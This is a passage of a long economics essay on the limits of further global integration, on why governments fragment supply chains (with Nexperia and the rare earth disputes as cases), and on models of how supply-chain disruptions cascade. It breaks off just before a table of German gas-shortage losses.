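India and Africa together have about three billion people, more than a third of humanity. In the podcast *Hexapodia LV*, Smith and DeLong are optimistic about world development because South and Southeast Asia are growing quickly, but they warn that Africa, Latin America and the Middle East may remain difficult for generations. Part of their case is that India has more people than Africa. Africa now has more, so more of the remaining room for integration is in places they consider difficult. One encouraging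 sign is that trade among developing countries grew about 9% in 2025, compared with 7.5% for all trade, with strong growth in Africa as well as East Asia, according to *Global Trade Update (April 2026)*.

Removing barriers inside countries also enlarges the market, even if international trade doesn't change. Smith's Highland nailmaker lived in the same kingdom as London's customers and still couldn't reach enough buyers. In India, lorries often queued for hours at state borders until the country replaced its patchwork of state taxes in 2017. China's household registration system still limits migrants' access to schools and other services in the largest cities, which discourages people from moving to better jobs.

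People are much less mobile than goods. Only 3.7% of the world's population lives outside its country of birth, according to Altman and Bastian. Workers who move from poor countries to rich ones often earn several times as much for similar work, so migration may offer some of the largest unused gains from further integration, though it is also one of the most politically difficult kinds.

### What the remaining barriers are worth

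Mokyr's point about diminishing returns is easiest to see with tariffs. A small tariff stops only the trades that were barely worthwhile. A larger one also stops trades that would have brought substantial gains, so the damage rises roughly with the square of the tariff:

loss ≈ ½ · e · m · t²

Here e is the trade elasticity, m is the share of spending on imports, and t is now the tariff rate. The table uses Antràs's figures for average world tariffs, an elasticity of 5 and an import share of 30%.

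| Year | Average tariff | Income lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| 2008 | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| 2017 | 5.2% | 0.2% |

By this estimate, governments had captured about 85% of the possible gain by 2017. Some have raised tariffs since then, and cutting them again would restore part of that gain rather than add to it.

The losses from other trade costs don't shrink in the same way. A tariff mostly transfers money to a government, while a delay at a port or a duplicate safety test wastes people's time. Removing these costs saves something on every shipment, so the total saving grows with trade. If such costs add 10% to the price of imports worth 30% of GDP, halving them would save about 1.5% of GDP, more than the entire loss from tariffs in 1986.

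In his essay for Reason, Mokyr was more worried about countries merging their laws and institutions. He thought every society eventually lets established interests block new technology, and that progress continues because another country takes the lead, which could not happen under a single world government. He pointed to the Roman and late Chinese empires as large, unified societies that stagnated. These examples are suggestive, but Rome and China differed from their rivals in many ways, and the world is far from political unification. Mokyr also supported open trade, so his essay is a poor source for the claim that trade has little left to offer.

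### When one supplier already serves the world

Some industries have few new customers left to reach. ASML already sells to nearly every company that can use its most advanced machines and is allowed to buy them, so adding another country to its market would usually add no buyers.

Becker and Murphy's theory strengthens this part of the argument, because integration also has little scale to add where coordination costs limit specialisation.

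Further integration has more to add where barriers divide a market that could support more specialised firms. Makers of railway signalling, for example, have long had to redesign equipment for each national network in Europe. A common standard lets them spread development costs over more track, even though trains already cross the borders.

A sole supplier's market can also grow without new countries joining it, because existing customers get richer. Before the war, the WTO expected world output to grow by 2.8% a year. At that rate, output would double in 25 years, which would add as much buying power as connecting a second world of the same size.

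This reply is partly circular, since incomes depend on the productivity growth that the pessimists expect to slow. If output grew by only 1% a year, it would take 70 years to double. But the market would keep expanding unless growth stopped altogether.

The value of extra scale does shrink for any one product. In the earlier example of a machine that costs $10 billion to develop, doubling sales from 250 to 500 reduces the total cost per machine by $20 million, and doubling them again reduces it by only $10 million. The larger benefit comes from machines that can recover their development costs only in the bigger market.

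### Less trade without less specialisation

Trade can also fall while specialisation stays the same. Smith and DeLong think China's decision to bring its supply chains home explains a substantial part of the retreat since 2008. China had become an enormous manufacturer while still relying on foreigners for much of its know-how, a situation they consider unstable.

Suppose a Chinese factory imports parts for $100 and exports the finished device for $150. Recorded trade is $250. If a Chinese specialist starts making the parts, recorded trade falls to $150, although two specialised firms still make the device. Such a shift to Chinese suppliers would fit Altman and Bastian's finding that goods trade has held steady relative to GDP outside China.

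Whether productivity suffers depends on why the switch happened, which trade figures don't show. If the Chinese supplier won the business because it was better or cheaper, the world gains. If it survives only because of subsidies, and the foreign supplier stays in business with fewer customers, the world pays for the same development work twice.

Krugman (2023) argues that better technology can also reduce trade. This could happen, for example, if manufacturing improves faster than transport. In a hypothetical case, a tool costs $100 to make at home and $80 abroad, and shipping costs $15, so buyers import it for $95. A new process then halves production costs in both countries, but shipping still costs $15. The home tool now costs $50 and the imported one $55, so buyers switch to the home tool and pay much less than before.

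Robots might reduce trade too, by making cheap foreign labour less useful. Cowen imagined firms building plants in Texas instead of abroad. Antràs reviews evidence that automation in rich countries has increased their imports from developing ones. Firms that automate have lower costs, so they sell more and need more parts. When hearing-aid makers switched to 3D printing, international trade in hearing aids rose by about 60%. More capable robots could still reverse this pattern, because it depends on some parts being harder to automate.

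### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Population is a separate limit. Even with no barriers, a shrinking population could mean fewer customers and inventors. The UN expects the world's population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models world output using UN population projections from 2017 and 2024. The newer projection has 8.9% fewer people in 2100, and output that year is about 10% lower. With the UN's low-fertility projection, output is a third lower. Even so, under the main 2024 projection output grows by 1.8% a year between 2050 and 2100, making the world market nearly two and a half times as large in 2100 as in 2050.

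That is fairly reassuring about customers, but the model doesn't test whether fewer people would mean fewer inventors and ideas. Benzell and colleagues take each region's underlying technological progress as given, so a smaller population reduces the number of workers but not the flow of ideas. Output per worker therefore grows at essentially the same rate under both projections.

Charles Jones concentrated on ideas in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model, the number of discoveries depends on the number of people, and discoveries are what raise productivity. If the population shrinks at a steady rate, the flow of ideas dwindles and productivity approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, its final level relative to today's is

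exp(g/d)

where g is the current growth rate of productivity and d is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1% a year, productivity ends up 2.7 times as high as today and then stops growing. If discoveries also get harder as knowledge accumulates, the ceiling becomes

(1 + b·g/d)^(1/b)

where b measures how quickly they get harder. With b equal to 3, productivity rises by only about 59%.

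This ceiling applies to a population that shrinks forever, which is a much stronger assumption than a peak in 2084. The number of researchers can also rise while the population falls, if countries train more of their people. Integration can still help a lot with this, because many talented people in poor countries have little access to laboratories or advanced training. Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model also suggests that sharing ideas matters more for growth than trading goods.

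Recent data on the exchange of ideas are discouraging. Smith and DeLong thought it kept growing after 2008, and Altman and Bastian agree that information flows grew the most over the past two decades. But since 2021, cross-border research collaboration and royalty payments for foreign intellectual property have declined, and international patenting has slowed.

Skilling expects China's working-age population to fall from about 980 million in 2022 to 770 million in 2050, and thinks automation and AI will partly make up for the loss. He cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate about 15% of work in China. If it did, the smaller workforce could do about 92% as much work as the 2022 workforce. AI has improved a great deal since that estimate, so the remaining gap may be smaller or disappear.

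The benefits might be very uneven. Benzell and colleagues describe an earlier model in which automation advances about ten times as fast as in the past. In that model, American GDP in 2050 is 71% higher than it would otherwise be, but world GDP hardly changes, because investment moves away from countries with cheap labour. The model includes the automation of production but not of research. The more discoveries machines make, the less the supply of ideas depends on the number of people, and the less Jones's ceiling matters.

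### A one-time boom

The argument holds only as a claim about the pace of integration. No other group of countries with a quarter or more of the world's people is waiting to enter the market as China and the other newcomers did, and average tariffs had little further to fall by 2017. A few of the most advanced industries already sell to almost every possible customer. Integration will therefore probably add less to growth over the next few decades than it did between 1986 and 2008.

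The world does not seem close to running out of room for further integration. Services, migration, research, and better links within and between poorer countries could all raise productivity further. But they depend on licences, schools, roads and immigration rules, which usually take longer to change than tariffs.

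## Why governments pull supply chains apart, and what it costs

Governments sometimes separate their economies, mostly because they fear one another. A supplier that serves the whole world saves its customers money, but it also gives power to any government that can order it to stop selling.

### How a supplier becomes a source of power

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how this power can arise without anyone planning it. Businesses tend to converge on a few hubs because large hubs are cheap to use and everyone else already uses them. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in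 more than 200 countries did, which made it a much larger chokepoint than the one the banks had feared.

A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Export licences for goods allow some of both, because the government can refuse them and applicants often have to reveal who their customers are and what they make.

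A government with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it give the orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect information from internet companies but had no legal means of making them cut off other countries. Countries that share control of a hub may have to act together, as with the EUV machine, which a Dutch company assembles around an American light source.

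Farrell and Newman tested their argument on finance and the internet and mentioned supply chains only as a likely extension. They expected the argument not to apply to commodities with many sellers. That exception probably covers kerosene and ordinary steel, but not mirrors for EUV machines.

### Why countries separate too far

Countries that fear being cut off can build their own alternatives. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what happens when they all do this without coordinating.

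In the model, one dominant country runs a global service, such as a payment system, and every other country has a weaker version at home. Each service works better the more firms use it. Each government first decides how far to let its firms rely on the global service. The dominant country then threatens to cut those firms off unless they pay it or change their behaviour. A firm will comply if it would lose less by doing so than by losing access, so the dominant country's power is the gap between the firm's profits with and without access.

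Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country earns 100 if it uses the global service freely. If the dominant country cuts it off, it earns only 60, because its own service has declined from lack of use. If it had blocked the global service from the start and built up its own, it would earn 70. The dominant country can demand up to 40 for continued access, which would leave the other country with 60. Its government foresees this, so it blocks the global service and the country earns 70. That is 30 less than it would earn without the threat, and the dominant country collects nothing.

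Both countries would do better if the dominant one could credibly promise to demand no more than 20. The other country would then keep 80 and stay. Clayton and colleagues see bodies like the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind, and suggest that weaker American and Chinese commitment to such rules helps explain the recent rush to separate.

Even this bargain can fail, because every country that leaves makes the global service less useful to the rest. If departures reduce the value of access to 85, a country that pays 20 for it keeps 65. That is less than the 70 it could earn alone, so it leaves too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

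Complete separation is an extreme result of the paper's simplest model, in which the dominant country takes everything it can. The more general model produces only a tendency toward separation. In both models, only one country makes threats, while in reality the United States and China can each retaliate.

A more practical finding is that power rises very steeply as a country approaches complete control of an input. The formula for the gains from trade can illustrate this. If a hostile country supplies a share *s* of an input, losing that supply multiplies the input's effective cost by (1 − s)^(−1/e), where *e* again measures how easily buyers can switch. With *e* equal to 2:

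| Share the hostile country controls | Cost of the input after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times as high |
| 85% | 2.6 times as high |
| 95% | 4.5 times as high |
| 99% | 10 times as high |

Reducing the hostile country's share from 95% to 85% more than halves the extra cost of a cut-off, even though most trade continues as before. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain a lot of security by diversifying a few key inputs, with little overall separation. They estimate that American power comes largely from finance, where the United States and its allies often control over 80 or 90% of what a target country uses, and that Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

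### Nexperia: one company becomes two

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes the cheap chips carmakers ran short of in 2025. Its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company on a US export blacklist. Nexperia produces its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China.

On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, including Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government used a national security order to limit Wingtech's control of Nexperia, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive. On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Late that month, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, citing unpaid bills.

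Carmakers had nothing to do with the dispute but suffered much of the damage. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October. It expected to lose about 110,000 vehicles and ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit because of the shortage.

The two governments backed down within weeks. China began granting exemptions from its ban in November, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. But the company stayed divided. According to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the court's restrictions were still in force in August 2026 and the headquarters was still withholding wafers. Wingtech's revenue for the first half of the year fell by 94%, though this exaggerates the damage because Wingtech had also been selling off its large business that assembled phones and other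 devices.

Each half of Nexperia has been trying to replace the other. The head of the Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*) that the business began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached early production with Chinese manufacturers in July and August 2026. It expects its three main product lines to have entirely Chinese supply chains by the end of the year. If so, replacing the wafers for some of the world's simplest chips will have taken about a year. The Chinese business also says some of its chips are now cheaper, because the new wafers are larger and hold more than twice as many. Nexperia could have adopted larger wafers without splitting up, so the saving isn't really a benefit of separation.

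Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that the Dutch side is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials are looking for investors. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company.

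### Rare earths: from tariffs to a temporary truce

China's rare earth controls have also gone through several rounds of retaliation:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | After steep US tariff increases, China requires export licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them |
| May 2025 | China's magnet exports fall about 74% below their level a year earlier; Ford closes a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki halts production of its Swift |
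| May–July 2025 | The United States restricts sales of chip design software and jet-engine parts to China, then both sides ease their controls |
| 9 October 2025 | China adds five more elements and extends its rules to foreign products that contain as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths |
| 30 October 2025 | Presidents Trump and Xi agree a truce, and China suspends the October rules for a year |
| 9 November 2026 | China extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 |

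AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the extension came during talks on a longer trade deal. The extension covers only the October rules, and the April licences still apply, as the newsletter Global Rift points out in *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also extended, until 27 January, a separate suspension of restrictions on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

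The known factory stoppages were short, and the licences have not caused a lasting fall in world supply. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but that sales to the United States were held down and Japan has faced new restrictions since January. China therefore seems to be using the licences to choose who gets magnets. It has also banned rare earth exports to 14 European companies. In October, its commerce ministry offered to keep approving licences for Europe and, in return, asked for help with licences that Chinese companies wanted (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026).

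China's position in rare earths is strongest in the later stages of production. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets but makes 94% of the strongest type of magnet. Planned projects elsewhere would meet well under a fifth of world magnet demand by 2035. But if the effect of diversification is as steep as Clayton and colleagues estimate, even a 15% share outside China would greatly weaken a threat to cut off supplies.

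The truce has probably lasted partly because each side can hurt the other. Cowen (2024), in *Why Liberal Cosmopolitans Should Worry About Supply Chains*, describes a similar standoff over COVID-19 vaccines. The EU considered blocking exports to Britain but held back because its own vaccine plants needed British inputs. India, by contrast, diverted promised vaccines to its own people, and the poorer countries that lost out had nothing to withhold in return. Mutual dependence seems to protect mainly countries that control chokepoints themselves.

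### What separation costs

The best-known estimate for chips comes from BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, the 2021 study that counted more than 50 concentrated points in the supply chain. It estimated that making every region self-sufficient would have required about $1 trillion of extra upfront investment and raised chip prices by 35–65%. An increase of that size would have added $280–520 billion to what customers paid for the same chips in 2025.

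These figures are now out of date, and they came from an industry seeking subsidies. BCG's co-author, the Semiconductor Industry Association, wanted a $50 billion American programme, which BCG thought could support 19 new fabs over ten years. BCG estimated that complete American self-sufficiency in manufacturing would cost more than $1 trillion, including more than $400 billion in government incentives. The comparison made $50 billion look modest, but the large gap is plausible because the last few inputs are usually the hardest to replicate.

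The cost difference at new fabs has so far been smaller than BCG's price estimates might suggest. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. In July 2025, Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost between 5% and 20% more. The analyst Dan Hutcheson estimated that processing a wafer there cost less than 10% more. TSMC has said its new overseas fabs will reduce its gross margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 points later.

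Public evidence for Europe and Japan is mostly about subsidies. Germany is contributing up to €5 billion to a TSMC-led fab in Dresden that costs about €10 billion, and Japan promised up to ¥476 billion, about two-fifths of the cost, for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto. These subsidies show what it took to attract a fab, which may be more or less than the difference in cost between locations.

These fabs all depend on the same Dutch, Japanese and American machines as fabs in Taiwan, and those machines make up much of the cost of an advanced chip. The Arizona figures therefore show what a second location costs, but they are little guide to the cost of copying the whole supply chain.

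International organisations have modelled much broader separation. In 2023, the IMF estimated that barriers to trade could reduce world output by between 0.2%, if separation is limited, and about 7%, if it is severe and economies adjust badly. For some countries, losing access to foreign technology as well could raise the loss to 8–12%. The WTO estimated in April 2025 that splitting the world into two rival blocs would eventually reduce output by nearly 7%. The OECD's 2025 *Supply Chain Resilience Review* found that if governments everywhere pushed production back home, trade would fall by more than 18% and output by more than 5%.

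A 7% loss equals a little more than two and a half years of growth at the recent rate of 2.8%. The annual loss would be large but far from a collapse. These long-run estimates exclude stoppages during the transition, such as Honda's, so they probably understate the cost of a sudden split.

The OECD also modelled whether bringing production home makes economies more stable, which is the usual reason for doing it. Output became less stable in more than half of the economies. Home production protects a country from foreign shocks but makes it harder to buy abroad when something goes wrong at home.

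### Do firms already buy enough protection?

Cowen argues that markets supply too little robustness. A company that pays for a second supplier bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its customers and their customers. Suppose a second supplier would cost a company $3 million a year and prevent average annual losses of $2 million for the company and $4 million for its customers. The company won't pay, although it and its customers would together gain $3 million a year. Suppliers may also prefer to be indispensable, because that lets them charge more.

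However, firms already pay for reliability, and the customers in this example could offer to share the cost. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had its suppliers keep several months' stock of chips, which helped it through the early part of the 2021 shortage. This arrangement works best when the customer knows which supplier matters. It is much harder for a carmaker to pay for a spare source of a chemical if it doesn't know that its chip supplier's supplier needs it.

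Governments may not know either. Cowen was surprised to learn in 2022 that American hospitals were short of dyes for medical scans because many came from a single Shanghai factory. Few officials would have put those dyes on a list of strategic goods in advance. Subsidies are therefore likely to go to whatever ran short in the last crisis, or to industries with good lobbyists.

Subsidies and import barriers can also create new chokepoints. If a subsidised domestic producer drives out foreign suppliers, the country again depends on one plant. US rules kept out most European baby formula, so parents faced shortages when one large American factory had problems in 2022. Cowen concludes that an essential input should come from several countries, including one's own.

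### A second supplier or a national one

Using both domestic and foreign plants is usually safer than self-sufficiency. Suppose every plant has a 3% chance of a serious accident each year, and a foreign plant has an additional 2% chance of a political cut-off. A country that relies on one foreign plant has about a 5% chance of losing its supply each year. Moving all production to one domestic plant reduces that chance to 3%. Using both plants reduces it to about 0.15%, provided that their failures are unrelated and either can expand to meet the whole demand.

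That spare capacity costs money. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, notes that diversification protects against coercion but creates redundancy and lowers efficiency. However, a second supplier that sells to several friendly countries can spread its costs over all their customers, while a national plant may have only one small market.

After China interrupted Japan's rare earth supplies in 2010, the Japanese government and the trading company Sojitz financed a second supplier, the Australian company Lynas, which mines in Australia and refines in Malaysia. Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. This protected Japan only partly, because Lynas mainly produced the lighter rare earths. Global Times reports that Japan's imports of raw materials for dysprosium, one of the heavier elements, fell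 by 82% in the first half of 2026.

A second supplier also offers little protection if it depends on the first. If China stops exporting magnets and the refined metals used to make them, a German magnet factory that buys those metals from China will stop production soon afterward. Allies are not always dependable either. The American rule that preceded the Nexperia dispute hit a company in the Netherlands, a close ally. The cheapest protection against such surprises may be to use suppliers under more than one friendly government.

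## How a local failure spreads, and what stops it

A factory that needs 100 irreplaceable inputs, each available 99% of the time, can run only about 37% of the time (0.99^100) if the shortages are unrelated. If it has two suppliers for each input that fail independently, it can run about 99% of the time. If a shared weakness also stops both suppliers of each input 0.1% of the time, the factory can run about 90% of the time.

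This arithmetic overstates the risk for most real products. ASML has about 900suppliers of parts for its machines. If each had a 1% chance of holding up production, ASML could build machines only about 0.01% of the time, yet it sold 327 in 2025. Its suppliers must be far more reliable than that, or its stocks must cover most shortages.

The arithmetic is also too optimistic, because suppliers have suppliers of their own. A production failure can spread from one firm to its customers and then to their customers, which is called a cascade.

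### Why output can drop suddenly

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model an economy in which every firm needs *m* specialised inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. A link between a firm and a supplier works with probability *x*. It can fail because of a late shipment, a strike or a misunderstood order. The model's main result is the reliability *r*, the share of firms able to produce:

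r = [1 − (1 − xr)^n]^m

A supplier delivers only if it can produce and the link works, which has probability xr. All *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)^n, so at least one delivers with probability 1 − (1 − xr)^n. The firm needs at least one supplier to deliver for each of its *m* inputs. The same *r* appears on both sides of the equation because, in a very long chain, a firm's suppliers are in the same position as the firm.

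With two inputs and two suppliers for each, *r* is about 97% when *x* is 0.90, and 86% when *x* is 0.85. At *x* = 27/32, or about 0.844, *r* is 79%. Below that value of *x*, the only solution is *r* = 0, so a tiny further decline in *x* stops all production.

The drop is sudden because backups stop working at about the same time everywhere. When suppliers are reliable, a firm that loses one of its two can nearly always turn to the other. As suppliers get less reliable, both fail at once more often, which makes the firm less reliable for its own customers. Above the threshold, this deterioration slows from one stage to the next and then stops, but below it, the deterioration slows only for a while before speeding up again.

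Applying the formula one stage at a time, starting from firms that need no specialised inputs, shows how much the result depends on the length of the chain:

| Chance that a link works | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages | 50 stages | Endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 87% | 83% | 79% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

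In a ten-stage chain, lowering *x* from 0.85 to 0.84 reduces reliability by about four percentage points, which is a nuisance but not a collapse. Few products have 50 successive stages of custom-made inputs. Chips and the machines that make them depend on each other, and this loop would act like an endless chain if every machine had to be new, but fabs can run for decades on the machines they already own. Stockpiles and standard parts shorten the chain in the same way.

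The threshold depends heavily on how many inputs a firm needs. With ten inputs instead of two, and still two suppliers for each, production collapses once *x* falls below about 0.97. A third supplier for each input lowers that threshold to about 0.87. When a firm needs only one specialised input, reliability declines smoothly to zero as *x* falls, with no sudden drop.

In Elliott and colleagues' model, an economy of middling productivity can settle right at the threshold because firms invest too little in making their supply links reliable. A planner acting for the whole economy would never choose that position. An economy at the threshold copes well with a fire at one factory but badly with slightly worse conditions everywhere, such as tighter credit or weaker courts.

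The closest historical case may be the end of Soviet planning, when many firms lost the system that had made their suppliers deliver. Blanchard and Kremer found in *Disorganization* (1997) that output fell most for the goods with the most complex production. That fits the model, but it isn't a clean test, because prices, subsidies and demand changed in the same years.

### The same shortage in the short run and the long run

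The cost of a shortage also depends on how long firms have had to adjust. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) gives the example of a 5% shortfall in integrated circuits, a market it estimates at $500 billion a year.

In the long run, the economy can make up the shortfall by putting more labour and materials into chipmaking. That costs roughly 5% of what customers already spent on chips, or $25 billion. In the short run, nobody can make more chips, so output of every product that contains them, directly or through its parts, falls by 5%. Those products are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times the long-run cost.

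Economists call the long-run rule Hulten's theorem. It makes cheap inputs look unimportant, a way of thinking that the economist Larry Summers mocked in 2013. Electricity is about 4% of the economy, so someone applying the rule carelessly would conclude that losing 80% of the electricity supply could reduce output by no more than about 3%.

The short-run figure is close to a worst case. It assumes that suppliers give every customer 5% less than usual, that nobody switches suppliers and that idle workers stay idle. If prices can adjust, chips go to the most valuable products, so a carmaker gets them before a maker of cheap toys. The $250 billion is also an annual rate, so a one-month shortage would cost about $21 billion.

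Elliott and Jackson find that the expected short-run loss rises in proportion to the number of inputs. As a share of output, it is roughly

S · p · c

where *S* is the number of inputs behind a typical final product, *p* is the chance that any one of them suffers a disruption, and *c* is the fraction of the input lost when that happens. With 100 inputs, a 0.1% chance of disruption and a 20% cut, the expected loss is 2%. With 200 inputs, it is 4%. If all 100 inputs go straight into the final product, the long-run loss is only about a hundredth of the short-run one, or 0.02%.

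This formula produces no sudden collapse because it assumes that disruptions are too rare for two to hit the same product at once. In the model with the threshold, many links are broken at any given time, and the danger comes from backups failing together.

Globalisation can make disruptions rarer but larger. When transport gets cheap enough, the lowest-cost producer of each good supplies everyone. Fewer producers can then fail, but each failure affects the whole industry. Suppose ten regional plants each have a 2% chance of closing for a year. The chance that at least one closes is 18%, and each closure removes a tenth of world supply. If one plant serves the world, the chance of a closure is only 2%, but a closure removes all of world supply.

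The average loss of supply is 2% a year in both cases. Customers can get through a 10% shortage by running down stocks and giving up their least important uses, but these measures don't help much for long when the whole supply disappears. Elliott and Jackson add that globalisation also creates new products with longer chains that cross more borders, so disruptions could become more frequent and larger.

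### How much stock is enough

Firms can also protect themselves by holding inventory. In *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) simulate firms whose productivity varies at random. Each firm needs several inputs, can't replace one with another, and orders extra in case of shortages.

They find a critical level of stock below which a large network eventually collapses, even without a shock to the whole economy. Above that level, shortages stay local. Total output also swings more widely as stocks approach the critical level, so an economy might become noticeably unstable before it broke down.

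The collapse is probably an exaggeration. In the main simulations, firms have six suppliers each and aim to hold more than two periods of spare stock. The network then breaks down only if a firm's productivity is so erratic that a typical bad period cuts it by more than half. Every firm's output then falls almost to zero and never recovers, because nothing outside the network can restart it. A real industry could restart with imports, old stocks or government help.

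Alternative suppliers can eliminate the danger. If a firm needs ten inputs, the simulated economy becomes safe when each input has just over three possible suppliers. Suppose every supplier has an even chance of a bad period. The chance that all *M* suppliers of an input have a bad period together is 1 in 2^M. A firm with ten inputs will therefore be short of fewer than one input on average if 2^M is greater than 10, which requires *M* to be above about 3.3. With 100 inputs, *M* only has to be above about 6.6.

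This result holds only if firms switch suppliers immediately and suppliers have their bad periods at different times. Martin and colleagues also suggest that competition pushes firms to cut stocks until the economy is close to the critical level, but this is a conjecture because they don't model the cost of holding stock. There is better evidence that stocks and alternative suppliers protect firms. Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues found in 2022 that French firms with low stocks or few other suppliers lost substantially more output in the pandemic.

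### Which firms carry the risk

Tax records let researchers study real supply networks instead of simulated ones. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) uses value-added tax data from 2015 to work out who sold to whom among roughly 100,000 firms in Ecuador, then calculates what would happen if particular firms stopped operating. In the calculation, when a firm stops, its customers lose an input, its suppliers lose sales, and both pass on some of the loss. A customer can replace a failed supplier only if that supplier was small compared with its industry.

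When two firms fail together, they usually do no more damage than the same two failures added up. In a random sample of two million pairs of firms, only 0.14% would do more than four times as much damage together as the sum of their separate losses. But a targeted search found 28 pairs whose joint failure would wipe out over 90% of national output, although no firm in them would reduce output by more than 10% by itself. In the most extreme pair, the separate losses add up to 0.36% of output, while the joint failure causes a loss of 94%, a 257-fold increase.

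When two firms fail together and the damage far exceeds the sum of their separate failures, the usual reason is that each was the other's backup. In Ecuador's crustacean industry, losing the largest cargo handler reduces the network's output by 6.5%, and losing the fifth-largest reduces it by 0.2%, but losing both reduces it by 35%. Firm size doesn't reliably identify these pairs, since losing the two largest cargo handlers reduces output by only 6.7%.

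In the Ecuadorian model, the failure of any one of 64 firms would reduce national production by more than 80%. Diem and colleagues applied the same kind of model to Hungary in 2022, using data on about 90,000 firms. They found that 0.035% of them, or about 32 firms, could each bring down roughly 23% of the country's output.

These losses are too large to treat as forecasts. If each of the 64 Ecuadorian firms had a 1% chance of failing each year, the country would have a 47% annual chance of losing most of its production. Important firms do go bankrupt, burn down or close for strikes, but national economies collapse far less often than that. The model leaves out most of how people respond to a failure, such as repairing the plant, importing the product or keeping a bankrupt firm open. The model is more useful for identifying firms that regulators should examine. The gap between 23% and 80%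 may reflect real differences between the two economies, or it may mean that the results are sensitive to modelling choices.

### What the 2011 earthquake did

The earthquake and tsunami that struck northeastern Japan in March 2011 let economists measure unusually well how a local failure spreads, because the disaster had nothing to do with how well the affected firms were run. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) traced its effects in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, using records of which firms traded with each other. Firms elsewhere in Japan grew about 3.8 percentage points less over the following year if they had a supplier in the disaster area, and about 3.1 points less if they had a customer there.

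They estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. Elliott and Jackson note that damage within the affected area accounts for less than 0.1 points of that, so most of the loss came from disruption spreading to the rest of the country. This supports the models' prediction that supply chains multiply a local shock, in this case about fivefold. Even so, one of the strongest earthquakes ever recorded reduced GDP by only about half a percent.

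The losses were far larger over shorter periods. Japanese car production in April 2011 was about 60% lower than a year earlier. A Renesas plant at Naka, which made control chips for much of the car industry, took nearly three months to restart. Boehm and colleagues found that American factories owned by Japanese companies cut their output about as much as their imports of Japanese parts fell, which means the factories found almost no substitutes in those months.

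Some sole suppliers turned out not to matter much. The German company Merck had the world's only plant for Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint glitter, at Onahama in the disaster area. When the plant closed, Ford and Chrysler restricted orders for certain colours. The closure did little damage because customers could still buy the same cars in other colours.

### The German gas debate

The most public argument about substitution took place in Germany in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports, and politicians and economists disagreed about what would happen if those imports stopped. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, thought the economic loss could reach 12% of GDP.

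In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated a loss of only 0.5–3%. They assumed that Germany would lose about 30% of its gas and that firms and households would find some ways to use less.

The disagreement was largely about one number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers can replace gas with other things. Let *a* be gas's share of the economy's costs, *G* the fraction of the gas that remains, and *s* the elasticity. A standard formula for the output that remains is

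[(1 − a) + a · G^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

If gas makes up 1% of costs, the losses are:

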